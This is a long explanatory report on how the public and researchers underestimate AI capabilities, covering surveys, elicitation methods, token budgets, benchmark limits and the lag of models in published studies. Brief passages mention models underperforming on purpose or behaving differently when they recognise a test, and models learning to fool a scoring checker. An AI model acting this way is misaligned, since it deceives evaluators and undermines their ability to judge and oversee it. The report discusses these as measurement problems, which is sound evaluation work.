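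In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults and published the full data, which *How do people think AI works?* (2026) reanalyses. Most people (86%) knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text. But when asked what happens when someone asks an AI a question, only 28% chose the answer the survey counted as correct, which was that the AI guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Another 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% that it follows a prewritten script, and 6% that a human writes each reply.

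People who believe that AI looks up its answers in a database may trust a made-up answer because they assume that somebody stored it as a fact. They may also underestimate AI, since a database cannot solve a problem that nobody has solved before.

People who know that chatbots generate text by predicting the next word can still misjudge what they can do. Many take "guessing the next word" to mean that AI cannot reason, although models that produce text this way have reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad. Chatbots with web search also look some things up.

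*What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026. Nearly half (48%) had heard or read a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022, though Pew dropped a short introduction from the question in 2026. People who have heard a lot about AI may still believe almost anything about what it can do. About half of those surveyed did not use chatbots at all.

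### What the public thinks AI can do

The polling company YouGov asked about present capability more directly in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey in which 1,122 American adults compared AI with professionals in various jobs, now and in ten years. The remaining respondents in each row answered "not sure."

| Task | AI better now | About equal now | AI worse now | AI better in ten years |
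|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 42% | 23% | 22% | 57% |
| Creating software | 29% | 24% | 27% | 44% |
| Conducting scientific research | 24% | 20% | 39% | 34% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 20% | 21% | 43% | 32% |
| Driving cars | 16% | 15% | 54% | 23% |

"Worse" was a defensible answer about software in August 2025, so the software row doesn't clearly show underestimation. GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of only about two and a quarter hours. The forecasts look more cautious, since fewer than half of respondents expected AI to be better than professional programmers even by 2035.

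In July 2026 YouGov asked 1,110 adults how AI compares with humans. On questions that require complex reasoning, 33% rated AI better and 28% rated it worse, a gap within the margin of error, so the public was about evenly split. More people rated AI better than worse on factual knowledge (44% to 18%), but fewer did on creativity (25% to 37%).

Whether the 28% were wrong depends on what kind of complex reasoning they had in mind. AI had been far better than nearly all humans at competition mathematics for at least a year. The sceptics had a better case about running an office, which also takes complex reasoning. YouGov (2026) found in June that 56% of American workers thought AI definitely or probably could not do other people's jobs as well as those people do. Hong's later trial at Epoch AI suggests that they were probably right about whole jobs.

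Some ratings of AI's abilities have fallen while the models improved. For several tasks, fewer Americans than before said AI does them better than people, and more said it does them about as well (Gallup, 2026). The share answering "better" rose only for helping students with homework, from 26% to 29%. The earlier ratings may have been too high. But Gallup also found that Americans had become less favorable towards AI in general, and some people probably rated its abilities lower because they liked it less.

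### Heavy users and everyone else

In YouGov's July survey, people who use AI a lot were more likely than those who rarely or never use it to rate it above humans in all three kinds of reasoning. Factual questions give little support to the explanation that using AI corrects outdated beliefs. In the Searchlight data, 27% of regular users knew how a chatbot produces its answer, compared with 28% of all respondents. Users were also slightly less likely than non-users to know that "hallucination" means making things up (49% compared with 52%).

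A larger survey found the same pattern a year later. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, 5,154 adults judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. They averaged 48% correct, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing. Daily users averaged 49%, yet 82% of them said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all respondents. Katherine Ognyanova, a coauthor of the survey, concluded that using AI seems to raise confidence considerably faster than knowledge.

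These statements test general knowledge about AI, and a programmer who gets them wrong may still know well what a coding model can do. Heavy users' higher ratings could therefore be more accurate, but the correlation between use and ratings doesn't show that using AI made them more accurate. People who already think AI is capable have more reason to use it. Other differences between people may also affect both use and ratings. For example, Republicans are more likely than Democrats to use AI and to rate it above humans. Users may also overrate AI, or learn only about the free or paid product they use.

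Rutgers found that the share of adults who had used a major AI tool grew from 50% in late 2024 to 72% in the summer of 2026, but Gallup's ratings mostly fell over the same period. This suggests that using AI does not reliably raise people's opinion of it. A better test would be to give a random half of a group access to a current model and survey everyone before and after. Without such an experiment, researchers could study the 31% of workers who say their job requires AI, because they did not choose to use it out of enthusiasm.

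### Why most survey questions cannot detect the gap

Many surveys measure attitudes toward AI, which can stay the same while its capabilities change greatly. According to Pew Research Center (2026), 51% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in August 2024, and 52% were in June 2026. Over roughly the same period, the best AI systems' time horizons grew from minutes to many hours. People can worry about AI because it is powerful or because it is unreliable, so their level of concern does not show what they think it can do.

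People also mean different things by "AI". When Pew asked what technology first came to mind, about three in ten named chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction, and 3% search engines. *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, by Second Raven, describes an October 2025 experiment in which researchers asked 500 adults whether they agreed that products using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. An AI interviewer then asked what they had been thinking of. Of those who thought only about effects on individuals, 62% agreed and 10% disagreed, compared with 31% and 39% of those who also considered society.

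What AI is compared with can also distort people's answers. YouGov asked whether AI is better at thinking than various public figures, and 52% said it was better than Donald Trump. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say so, which presumably reflects their opinion of Trump more than their opinion of AI. Questions with a right answer avoid this problem, but many of them don't test knowledge of what AI can do. YouGov, for instance, has asked people what "LLM" stands for.

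### A question with a checkable answer

A useful question would specify the task, the date, the level of access and what counts as success. For officials and technical readers, METR's measurements make this possible:

> A skilled programmer who is new to a project needs three hours for a certain software task. Suppose the best AI system available to the public today tries 100 different tasks of this length, with no human help. How many will it complete correctly?

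In February 2026, the best public model in METR's data was Claude Opus 4.6, with horizons of about 12 hours at 50% success and a little over one hour at 80%. These imply a steepness β of about 0.6, which gives an answer of about 70 on METR's curve. The 50% horizon is uncertain (5 to 66 hours), so a fair scorer would accept any answer from 58 to 86. With the same steepness, the answer would have been about 46 for GPT-5 and 14 for GPT-4o.

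The answer also indicates how old a belief is. Rearranging the curve gives the time horizon that a respondent has in mind, where t is the length of the task and p is the share they expect the AI to complete:

implied horizon = t × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Someone who answered 30 in February 2026 was describing a model with a time horizon of about 44 minutes. The true figure was 16 times longer, or four doublings. METR had by then published doubling times of 89 to 131 days for recent models, which would make that belief between a year and a year and a half out of date. Any one answer may be a guess, so this calculation is better applied to the median of a group.

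Most of the public would find such a question hard to answer. Pollsters could instead ask whether any AI system has yet done certain things, such as beating professionals at six-player poker (2019) or reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (2025). The list should include some things that no AI has done, to catch people who say yes to everything. If most of a group know about the first achievement but not the second, their picture of AI probably dates from between 2019 and 2025.

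## How testing methods leave abilities undetected

Any question about what AI can do today needs an answer key, and the key comes from tests that may themselves miss part of a model's ability. The elicitation gap measures how much they miss. For a fixed model, a fixed set of tasks and a stated budget of computation,

elicitation gap = best score found − score reported

A comparison of testing methods has to keep the model, tasks and budget the same, or the difference in scores will partly reflect those changes. Even then, the model may be able to score higher than the best result found so far, so the true gap can be larger than the measured one. Researchers also have to search for better methods on separate practice tasks, as METR does, because the best result from trying fifty prompts on the real test is partly luck.

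### Prompts and reasoning

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) reported that a change of prompt tripled a model's score on school-level arithmetic word problems. Google's PaLM model received eight solved examples before each problem. It solved 18% of the problems when the examples contained only questions and answers, and 57% when they also showed the working. PaLM imitated the worked examples by writing out its own steps, and it could build on each step it had written.

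Developers have since trained models to reason this way without examples, and the behaviour can be turned on with a reasoning mode. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it published scores with the mode off and on. Turning it on raised the model's score on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for American high-school students, from 23% to 61%.

More reasoning does not always help. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can arrange scattered information into a hierarchy. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Terra used 12% more tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes), and its score changed by −1.0 points, with a 95% interval from −3.0 to +0.7. Because 12% is a small increase, this is a weak test of how much more reasoning would affect the score.

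The form of the question can also hide what a model knows. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, tested models on the grammar of 101 languages. Each item pairs a correct sentence with an incorrect one that differs in a single inflection, so guessing scores 50%. When the researchers asked the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 which sentence was correct, it scored 54.5%. It scored 80.9% when they instead compared the probabilities it assigned to the two sentences, and 83.2% when they also added a short opening sentence in the language being tested.

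The version of Llama that Meta had trained to follow instructions showed nearly the same pattern as this raw "base" version, scoring 57.3% when asked and 79.2% by probability. But the base version of Google's Gemma 4 did about equally well both ways, and its trained version did better when asked (82.3% against 76.1%). A tester therefore can't assume that the same method will bring out the most from each new model.

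### Tools and harness

A model that can only read a question and reply cannot run a program to see whether it works. In 2024 Yang and colleagues published *SWE-agent*, a harness that lets a model open files, edit them and run tests. They tested it on SWE-bench, a large collection of faults from real software projects. GPT-4 Turbo fixed 12.5% of the faults with SWE-agent, compared with 1.3% when it received some of the project's files and had to answer in one go.

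The choice of harness seems to matter much less once every harness being compared provides tools and a way to keep working. In a February note, METR (2026) compared its own harnesses with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI, and found no statistically significant difference. Many people had expected the products to do far better because the companies had put so much work into them. METR resampled its results many times to see how often each harness came out ahead. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's simplest harness in 50.7% of the samples, essentially a tie. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's harness in only 14.5%.

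METR's explanation is that the products are designed for a person to check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more, though no user was there to reply. METR also found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers for containing stray spaces or line breaks, and rescored them. Without that check, the formatting errors would have made the products seem less capable than they were.

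Several small losses can still add up to a large one. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with nine features of a test setup. If each feature preserves 95% of what the model could do, and the losses multiply, 63% remains. At 90% each, 39% remains. Real losses are not independent, because a good harness can partly make up for a poor prompt. Their own estimates for single features also include the effects of changing the model, so the illustration does not show how large the losses usually are.

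### The inference budget

Testers normally stop a run after a set number of tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, raised these limits far above the usual level. They ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. A model could submit up to 999 answers, one after another. Half of the runs gave the model feedback on whether each answer was right, and the other half only confirmed that the answer had been saved.

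| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit | Points gained from the raised limit | Points gained by resubmitting, no feedback | Points gained by resubmitting, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| TerminalBench (work on a computer's command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 8.4 | 12.4 |
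| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 12.7 | 15.7 |

The gains in the table overlap because models use some of the extra tokens to produce more answers. Raising the token limit added little on the two software benchmarks because testers already allow millions of tokens there. It also made almost no difference on HealthBench, even though the usual limit there is tiny and was raised more than 600-fold. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied enormously between models.

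Newer models usually made better use of a large budget. AISI had seen this before in its cybersecurity tests, as had Irregular, a company that limited turns instead of tokens. The newer models gained mostly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably, and less consistently by using fewer tokens.

According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the best models' time horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to about 14, at 80% success. One of AISI's exercises, a simulated attack on a network, would take an expert around 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

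AISI explains this by how much work long tasks require. Across its own hacking tasks and METR's software tasks, the tokens needed rise nearly in proportion to the time a person needs. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and it hides more of what models can do as they become able to do longer tasks. On Epoch AI's MirrorCode, in which a model has to rebuild an existing program from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to get further than earlier models could.

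Setting the budget too low also makes progress look slower than it is. For models from the past year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. At that ratio, a horizon that seemed to double every eight months would really be doubling every five. People who forecast from low-budget scores therefore underestimate both what models can do now and how fast they are improving.

In METR's February test, raising the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million barely changed its time horizon. This seems to conflict with AISI's result, but 8 million is already more than three times AISI's lower limit, and most of METR's tasks at the time took people eight hours or less. The two results are consistent if a larger budget helps only until it covers the longest task the model could otherwise finish. For Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about five hours, 8 million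 tokens may already have been enough.

### Repeated attempts

If each independent try succeeds with probability p, the chance that k tries all fail is (1 − p)^k, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a task one time in ten has an 88% chance of solving it at least once in 20 tries. A score based on a single try per task can therefore greatly understate what the model can do.

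The formula applies to one task at a time, so using an average score gives the wrong answer. Suppose a model's average score on a benchmark is 10% because it succeeds one time in five on half of the tasks and never on the rest. With twenty tries at each task, it would solve about 49% of them, but putting the 10% average into the formula gives 88%. Real results lie somewhere in between, as with GPT-5, which failed every attempt at a third of the tasks near its time horizon.

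The larger difficulty is knowing which answer is right. Twenty tries with a 10% chance of success each produce about two correct answers and 18 wrong ones, and a user who cannot tell them apart gains nothing from the extra tries. Some correct answers are easy to recognize, as when a program passes its tests, a proof checker accepts a proof, or a stolen password opens the account. But even occasional errors by a checker remove much of the benefit. Suppose the checker accepts every correct answer and also one wrong answer in 20, and the user takes the first answer it accepts. The chance of getting a correct answer within 20 tries falls from 88% with a perfect checker to 66%.

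Voting is a common substitute for a checker, and it works when the right answer comes up more often than any other. Otherwise, it may add little. In *InfoOrgBench*, combining three runs of GPT-5.6 Terra by majority vote raised the score by 0.5 points, and combining them by consensus lowered it by 0.2. Choosing the best run for each task using the answer key would have raised the score by 4.5 points. The runs contained better answers, but neither method of combining them could pick those answers out.

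On Humanity's Last Exam, too, resubmitting added 25 points when models learned whether each answer was right, but only 9 when they did not. Even the 9 points are a generous count, because McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any of a model's answers was correct, whether or not the model stayed with it. When they counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks, so part of the gap may close as models get better at judging answers.

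The relevant score depends on who is using the model. An attacker testing a system for weaknesses generally needs only one attempt to succeed, so the chance of at least one success in many tries matters most, unless a failed attempt sets off an alarm. The score for a single try is more relevant to a doctor who gets one answer about one patient.

### Extra training

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed what developers can add to a finished model. These "post-training enhancements" include prompts, tools, harnesses and ways of choosing among answers, as well as extra training. To compare them, the researchers estimated how much the computation used in the original training would have had to increase to bring the same improvement. For most enhancements the increase was more than fivefold, and for some it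 was more than 20-fold. Extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

These estimates are rough, and they rely on benchmarks where an enhancement's inventors had already shown that it worked, so gains elsewhere are probably smaller. But they help to explain one of the forecasting failures of 2022. Minerva, which scored 50% on the MATH benchmark when superforecasters had expected 13%, was PaLM with further training on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. PaLM itself scored about 9%. The further training raised this to 34% with one answer per problem, and taking the most common of many answers raised it to 50%. Google had described PaLM publicly almost three months before, so a good part of the surprise was how much a modest addition could improve a known model.

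One can object that Minerva learned new mathematics from all those papers, in which case the extra training added ability and did not just reveal it. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, avoided this problem by training models without any outside answers. Suppose the task is to mark solutions to arithmetic problems as right or wrong. Their program starts with a few examples, about eight, that carry random labels, and adds more one at a time. The model predicts each new label from the labels already there. The program then repairs contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both marked as right, and scores the whole set:

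U = α × P − I

Here P is the sum of the log probabilities the model gives each label when it sees all the others. It is high when the labels follow a single idea the model already has, such as "this solution is correct". I is the number of contradictions, and α sets the balance between P and I. The program keeps a new label if U rises, and sometimes when U falls, so that it can recover from an early mistake. Finally, the researchers train the model on the resulting labels.

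On tests of arithmetic and common misconceptions, this method worked as well as training on the correct answers, while a carefully designed prompt often did no better than guessing. The researchers suspected a mistake, so they made a copy of the data without the answers and ran everything again. One of them also reproduced the result with a different model and separate code.

One experiment used a task on which models are much better than people. The model had to pick which of two blog posts was written by a man, when the other was by a woman. Five people who labelled 100 test pairs were right 60% of the time. The model was right 80% of the time after training on its own labels, the same as after training on the true answers.

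Two ordinary methods did not fully bring out this ability: prompting with examples that people had labelled, and the standard training that turns a model into a commercial chatbot. The people had labelled only 54% of the examples correctly, so the examples mostly demonstrated guessing. The same could happen with any ability above human level, because the testers' own examples would be worse than what the model can do.

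Unsupervised elicitation can also miss abilities. The researchers made pairs of poems and arbitrarily defined the better poem in each pair as the one containing the word "sun". The method did no better than chance, because the model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. Yet a language model can surely tell whether a poem contains a given word when asked, so a failure of unsupervised elicitation is poor evidence that the model lacks the ability.

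### Asking the model

Models' estimates of their own chances of success are inaccurate, so asking a model what it can do is an unreliable substitute for testing it, though it would take much less work. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) compared models' estimates of their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks with their results when they separately attempted the tasks. Every model overestimated how many it would solve. Most predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve, but larger and newer models were generally no better at this, though Claude models did improve.

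In a second experiment, each model was offered nine jobs in a row and earned a dollar for each success and lost a dollar for each failure. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could do about half of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to decline about half of the offers and made money. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. Sonnet succeeded by becoming more cautious, although it got no better at telling which jobs it could do. On longer software tasks, the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked.

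The newest models in this study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later ones may estimate their own abilities more accurately. For now, models overestimate their abilities while most tests underestimate them, and the size of the models' error varies, so their estimates can't be used to correct test scores. Models might also do badly on purpose, or behave differently because they recognise a test, and testers cannot assume that better prompts or larger budgets would correct for this.

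### When the tests run out

Better elicitation can't reveal more ability once a model has solved nearly all the tasks. METR (2026) noted in its February progress report that the tasks behind its original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. In May, METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The uncertainty interval for Opus 4.6 was very wide because so few tasks remain near the top of the range. Cotra adds that METR more often had to guess how long a person would take on the longest tasks. One of the time-horizon paper's main authors had already complained in a January note (METR, 2026) that many people overstate the precision of these measurements.

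The title of METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, describes capabilities as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure". METR had added much longer tasks, and public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on them. Cybersecurity testers have the same problem. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came close to 100% in AISI's tests, and that the newest models were starting to exceed what those tests could measure.

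Harder tasks can be written, but measuring how long they take a person is expensive. The essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of fifty new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialists' time and easily cost over a million dollars, not including the cost of writing the tasks. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, cost about a hundred thousand dollars, which shocked many academics in 2024.

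Spending more money does not fully solve the problem of measuring human times either, because METR's averages leave out the people who failed, who would presumably have needed longer. ErnestScribbler found that taking the failed attempts into account raises models' time horizons by 28 to 47%. METR's published horizons may therefore be too low because of how it calculates human times.

Open-ended tasks have no fixed maximum score, but people have to judge the results, which is slow and partly a matter of taste. Newsroom America describes one of METR's attempts, in which models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Results like this show that the best models still have room to improve, but there is no agreed scale for measuring how far behind they are.

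### When a score is too high

A score overstates a model's ability when its success depended on something that a new task of the same kind would lack. The clearest example is a model that has already seen the answers. Academics have spread test material by pasting it into chatbots whose owners may train on the conversations. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit in which Balloccu and colleagues examined 255 studies that used ChatGPT and found that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million benchmark samples in one year. Exposure doesn't prove that a developer trained on the samples or that a model remembers them. A good way to find out is to test the model on new questions of the same difficulty.

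A developer can also raise a score without seeing the questions. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original chart relied on only a handful of tasks between two and four hours long, and that most of these were cybersecurity contests. A public paper describes each task's topic. Training a model on such contests would make it better at them, and the chart would show this as a longer time horizon for software work in general. The post does not show that any company did this.

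Gamed scoring is harder to catch with fresh questions, because a model that has learned to fool the checker can do the same on a new task. Testers have to review the runs themselves, as METR does. Feedback and unlimited attempts make the problem worse. For example, a model that is told when an answer is wrong can answer a multiple-choice question by elimination. McFadyen and colleagues left multiple-choice questions out of their version of Humanity's Last Exam.

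How unrealistic a test budget is depends on what the same work would cost if a person did it. At a price of, say, $5 per million tokens, a run of 50 million tokens costs $250 and a run of a billion costs $5,000. Fourteen hours of a security specialist's time costs far more than $250, so a customer might well pay for the kind of run behind AISI's 14-hour horizon. Spending $5,000 makes sense for a task that would take an engineer weeks, but not for one that would take an afternoon. If nobody would pay for the run that produced a score, the score does not measure capability under practical conditions, though it may once prices fall.

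A correct score can also mislead when people apply it to other work. METR found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with what OpenAI and Google have reported about work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolation accounts for an unknown part of the gap, but the direction fits METR's result. Benchmark tasks have clear instructions and a definite end, which much office work lacks.

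### What a tester can conclude

A score is normally only a lower bound on a model's ability, so a tester can make a failure more informative by raising the computation budget until the score stops improving. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" on this basis, by checking whether more computation still lets a model solve harder tasks.

When one way of using more compute stops raising a model's score, the tester has not necessarily found the limit of what the model can do. On HealthBench, extra tokens added almost nothing to scores, but letting models revise their answers added about 14 points.

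Two models can be compared fairly only at the same budget, and preferably at several, because a newer model's advantage may appear only at the largest budgets. A newer model with a higher overall score may still be unable to do some things the older one could. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. A tester who has to rule out a dangerous ability therefore needs to test each new model from scratch and leave a safety margin above the best score found.

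## Why published research describes older models

Academic research adds a delay to the problems of testing. After researchers choose a model, they run experiments, write them up and wait for reviewers, while companies release better models. In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) measured the age of the models in 40 studies published between July 2025 and July 2026. At publication, the newest model in each study had a median age of 281 days. The median was 395 days for journal articles and 56 for preprints, which researchers post online before review. Iacono chose the studies for variety, so they are not a representative sample, but they give realistic numbers for a hypothetical paper on medical diagnosis. Medical journals take about six months from submission to publication, according to figures collected by Gringras and Salahshoor.

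- Month 0: a company releases a model.
- Month 7: researchers have tested it and submit their paper.
- Month 13: a journal publishes the paper, and a newspaper reports it the same week.
- Month 25: a health ministry issues guidance that cites the abstract.

The twelve months between publication and the guidance are a guess. If the model was the best available in month 0, and METR's time horizon doubled every 131 days, the best models could handle tasks about 8 times as long by publication and 56 times as long by the time of the guidance. That doubling rate comes from software tasks, and nobody has a comparable figure for diagnosis. Instant peer review would have shortened the 25 months by only six.

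### The audit of 18,574 papers

Gringras and Salahshoor measured the lag on a much larger scale, and in capability as well as time. They searched OpenAlex, an index of academic work, for papers on language models from January 2022 to April 2026. Of 112,303 candidates, 18,574 qualified because they tested a named model on an applied task, for example in medicine, law, education, programming or science, and reported a numerical result. For each paper they calculated

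gap = score of the best public model at the time of testing − score of the best model tested

The scores come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one number. Models have not all been tested on the same benchmarks, so Epoch AI uses a statistical method from educational testing to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together. It set the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so only differences between scores are meaningful. In the four pairs of models that Gringras and Salahshoor compared, one major generation added about 12 points.

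Among the 12,668 papers whose models had a score, the median gap was 10.45 points. The best public models gained about 12.5 points a year over roughly the same period, so the median gap equals about ten months of progress. About 17% of the papers tested the best model available. The gap widened by an average of 4.07 points a year, which means the models in papers improved about two-thirds as fast as the best ones.

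The gap widened unevenly, with a median of 12.63 points in 2023, 2.21 in 2024 and 14.01 from 2025 onwards. The 2023 figure is the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the two models that dominated research that year. By 2024 many researchers had moved to GPT-4, and companies had probably not yet released anything much better, so the gap briefly narrowed.

Gringras and Salahshoor divide the lag into three components. *Temporal lag* arises when newer models have overtaken the one in the paper. *Tier lag* arises when researchers test a weaker model, such as GPT-4o mini, although a stronger one from the same family, such as GPT-4o, is available. The third is unreported settings, which prevent readers from telling how much of a model's ability the test brought out.

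The result for tier lag is weak. Among 4,014 papers that tested a model with a stronger sibling available, the median distance to that sibling was 12.63 points, but the rule for including papers guaranteed a positive number. In 2,588 of the papers, the siblings were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which qualified because their recorded release dates were exactly 90 days apart, the longest interval the rule allowed. OpenAI's own date for GPT-4 puts them 91 days apart, which disqualifies the pair. With that date the median falls to 8.54, and on another capability index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, it is zero.

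The evidence on settings is much stronger. Only 21.2% of full texts on models with a reasoning mode stated whether it was on, and only 2.2% of abstracts did. Only 36 of 3,052 papers reported every applicable setting. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts nevertheless draw conclusions about "AI" or language models as a class, and the odds of this rose by 23% a year. Such a conclusion may be reasonable if the researchers tested a dozen leading models, but the audit did not separate papers that did so from papers that tested one weak model.

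The audit also counted papers with three failings at once: a gap of at least 12 points, a fault in the settings or their reporting, and a general conclusion about AI without any human comparison. This "compound failure" affected 8.9% of papers in fields where one would expect a human comparison. Under other definitions, the rate rises to 36.8% if either a general conclusion or a missing comparison counts as the third failing, and falls to one paper in 9,434 if a paper must have all three of the settings faults that the audit looked for.

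Gringras and Salahshoor multiply nine losses together, which leaves 39% of a model's ability if each factor preserves 90%. They also applied this method to scores on SWE-bench Verified, in an example where nine downgrades lower a score from 80.8% to 9.9%. Only three of the nine steps were measured directly on that benchmark, and each of those also involves switching to an older model. The other six are estimates, and the calculation again treats the losses as independent, so it can't show how much ability a typical paper misses.

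### How well the finding holds up

The test dates are the largest source of uncertainty. Only 18.4% of the full texts stated when the researchers ran their tests, so for most papers Gringras and Salahshoor assumed 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay gives a median gap of 14.84 points, and assuming a one-year delay gives 3.83. In the 746 papers that stated a date and had a scored model, the median was 3.52, which is little more than three months of progress. The audit can't show whether this is because most researchers run their tests more than 180 days before publication or because those careful enough to report a date also choose better models.

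A smaller gap at the time of testing would reflect better on the researchers but wouldn't help readers, who see the paper only after publication. The no-delay figure is more relevant to readers because it compares most papers' models with the best ones available on publication day. By that measure, the median paper is about 14 months behind when it appears.

Many researchers also wrote only "ChatGPT" without naming the model. The audit treated this as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which affected 1,897 papers in the main analysis. The full text of 189 of these papers named the actual model, and it showed that the assumption had made the gap too large in 119 cases and too small in none. If "ChatGPT" alone always meant the best OpenAI model then available in the product, the overall median would fall from 10.45 to 2.21. That assumption is surely too generous, since many people used the free version. Leaving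 out all the papers that said only "ChatGPT" gives a median of 7.49, which is probably a better estimate than 10.45.

An AI system, DeepSeek's V4 Flash, read and coded the papers. The two researchers also coded a sample, but they agreed on a paper's main model less often than their plan required. Under the plan, they should have stopped to fix this before going on, but they did not. They later chose each paper's main model by a fixed rule, taking the highest-scoring model on the AI's list. Other ways of choosing it gave median gaps between 10.45 and 14.01, so coding errors of this kind do not overturn the result. The AI also missed about a quarter of the general claims that the researchers found, so the 52.5% is a corrected estimate. Using only one researcher's labels as the standard would make it 50.2% or 58.6%, depending on the researcher.

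If old models make research too pessimistic, papers with negative conclusions should test older models than papers with positive conclusions. Gringras and Salahshoor predicted this but did not find it. Overall, the gap was 0.29 points smaller in negative papers, with a 95% interval from 0.79 smaller to 0.20 larger. In journals alone, the gap was 0.90 points larger in negative papers, but in preprints it was 1.72 points smaller.

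Better models might still reverse many negative findings. Researchers with access to strong models may choose harder tasks, which would hide the effect in a comparison between papers. But the audit provides no evidence that the lag makes the literature more negative, and a paper's conclusion can still be correct even if it tested an older model.

### The medical literature

In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) examined 11,628 records from PubMed, the main index of medical research. They measured how old the newest model named in each title or abstract was when the study was published. The average age rose from four months in early 2023 to 18 months in the spring of 2026. Part of this rise is automatic, because a model gets three months older every quarter. If researchers had kept using the models of 2023, the average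 would have reached almost 33 months, but their move to newer models offset about 56% of the increase due to aging.

Randomised trials, which provide the strongest evidence because they decide by chance who gets the AI, tested models about 14 months older than those in other empirical studies. About 62% of the trials used a model family that its developer no longer updated, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families that were still being updated, trials were no further behind than other studies. Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that trials are out of date because of the models researchers choose, and that the length of a trial matters little.

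That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Only 22 trials remained in the last comparison, as Bin Tareaf and colleagues acknowledge. More seriously, they dated each model family by its latest release before publication, whichever version the trial had tested. A two-year trial of the first GPT-4 would therefore look as current as a trial that tested the newest GPT-4 a month before publication, so a long trial of a GPT-4 model could hardly show a long lag. Developers may also stop updating a family after a trial has begun, in which case the model became obsolete because the trial was long.

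The other audit shows how a summary of the literature can be as dated as the studies it covers. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) found 4,609 peer-reviewed studies from January 2022 to September 2025. Only 1,048 used real patient data, and 19 of those were prospective randomised trials. OpenAI's models made up 65.7% of all models tested. In 1,046 direct comparisons, language models outperformed humans 33% of the time. This figure pools almost four years of results, many of them from models that were already old when the studies appeared, so it doesn't describe the current state of medical AI. At least a quarter of the studies also had fewer than 30 subjects or cases, so many of the comparisons are imprecise regardless of the model's age.

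### What happens when researchers repeat a test

Researchers can directly check whether a conclusion still holds by running the old test on a newer model, but they seldom do. Only 3 of Iacono's 40 studies clearly repeated part of their work with a successor model.

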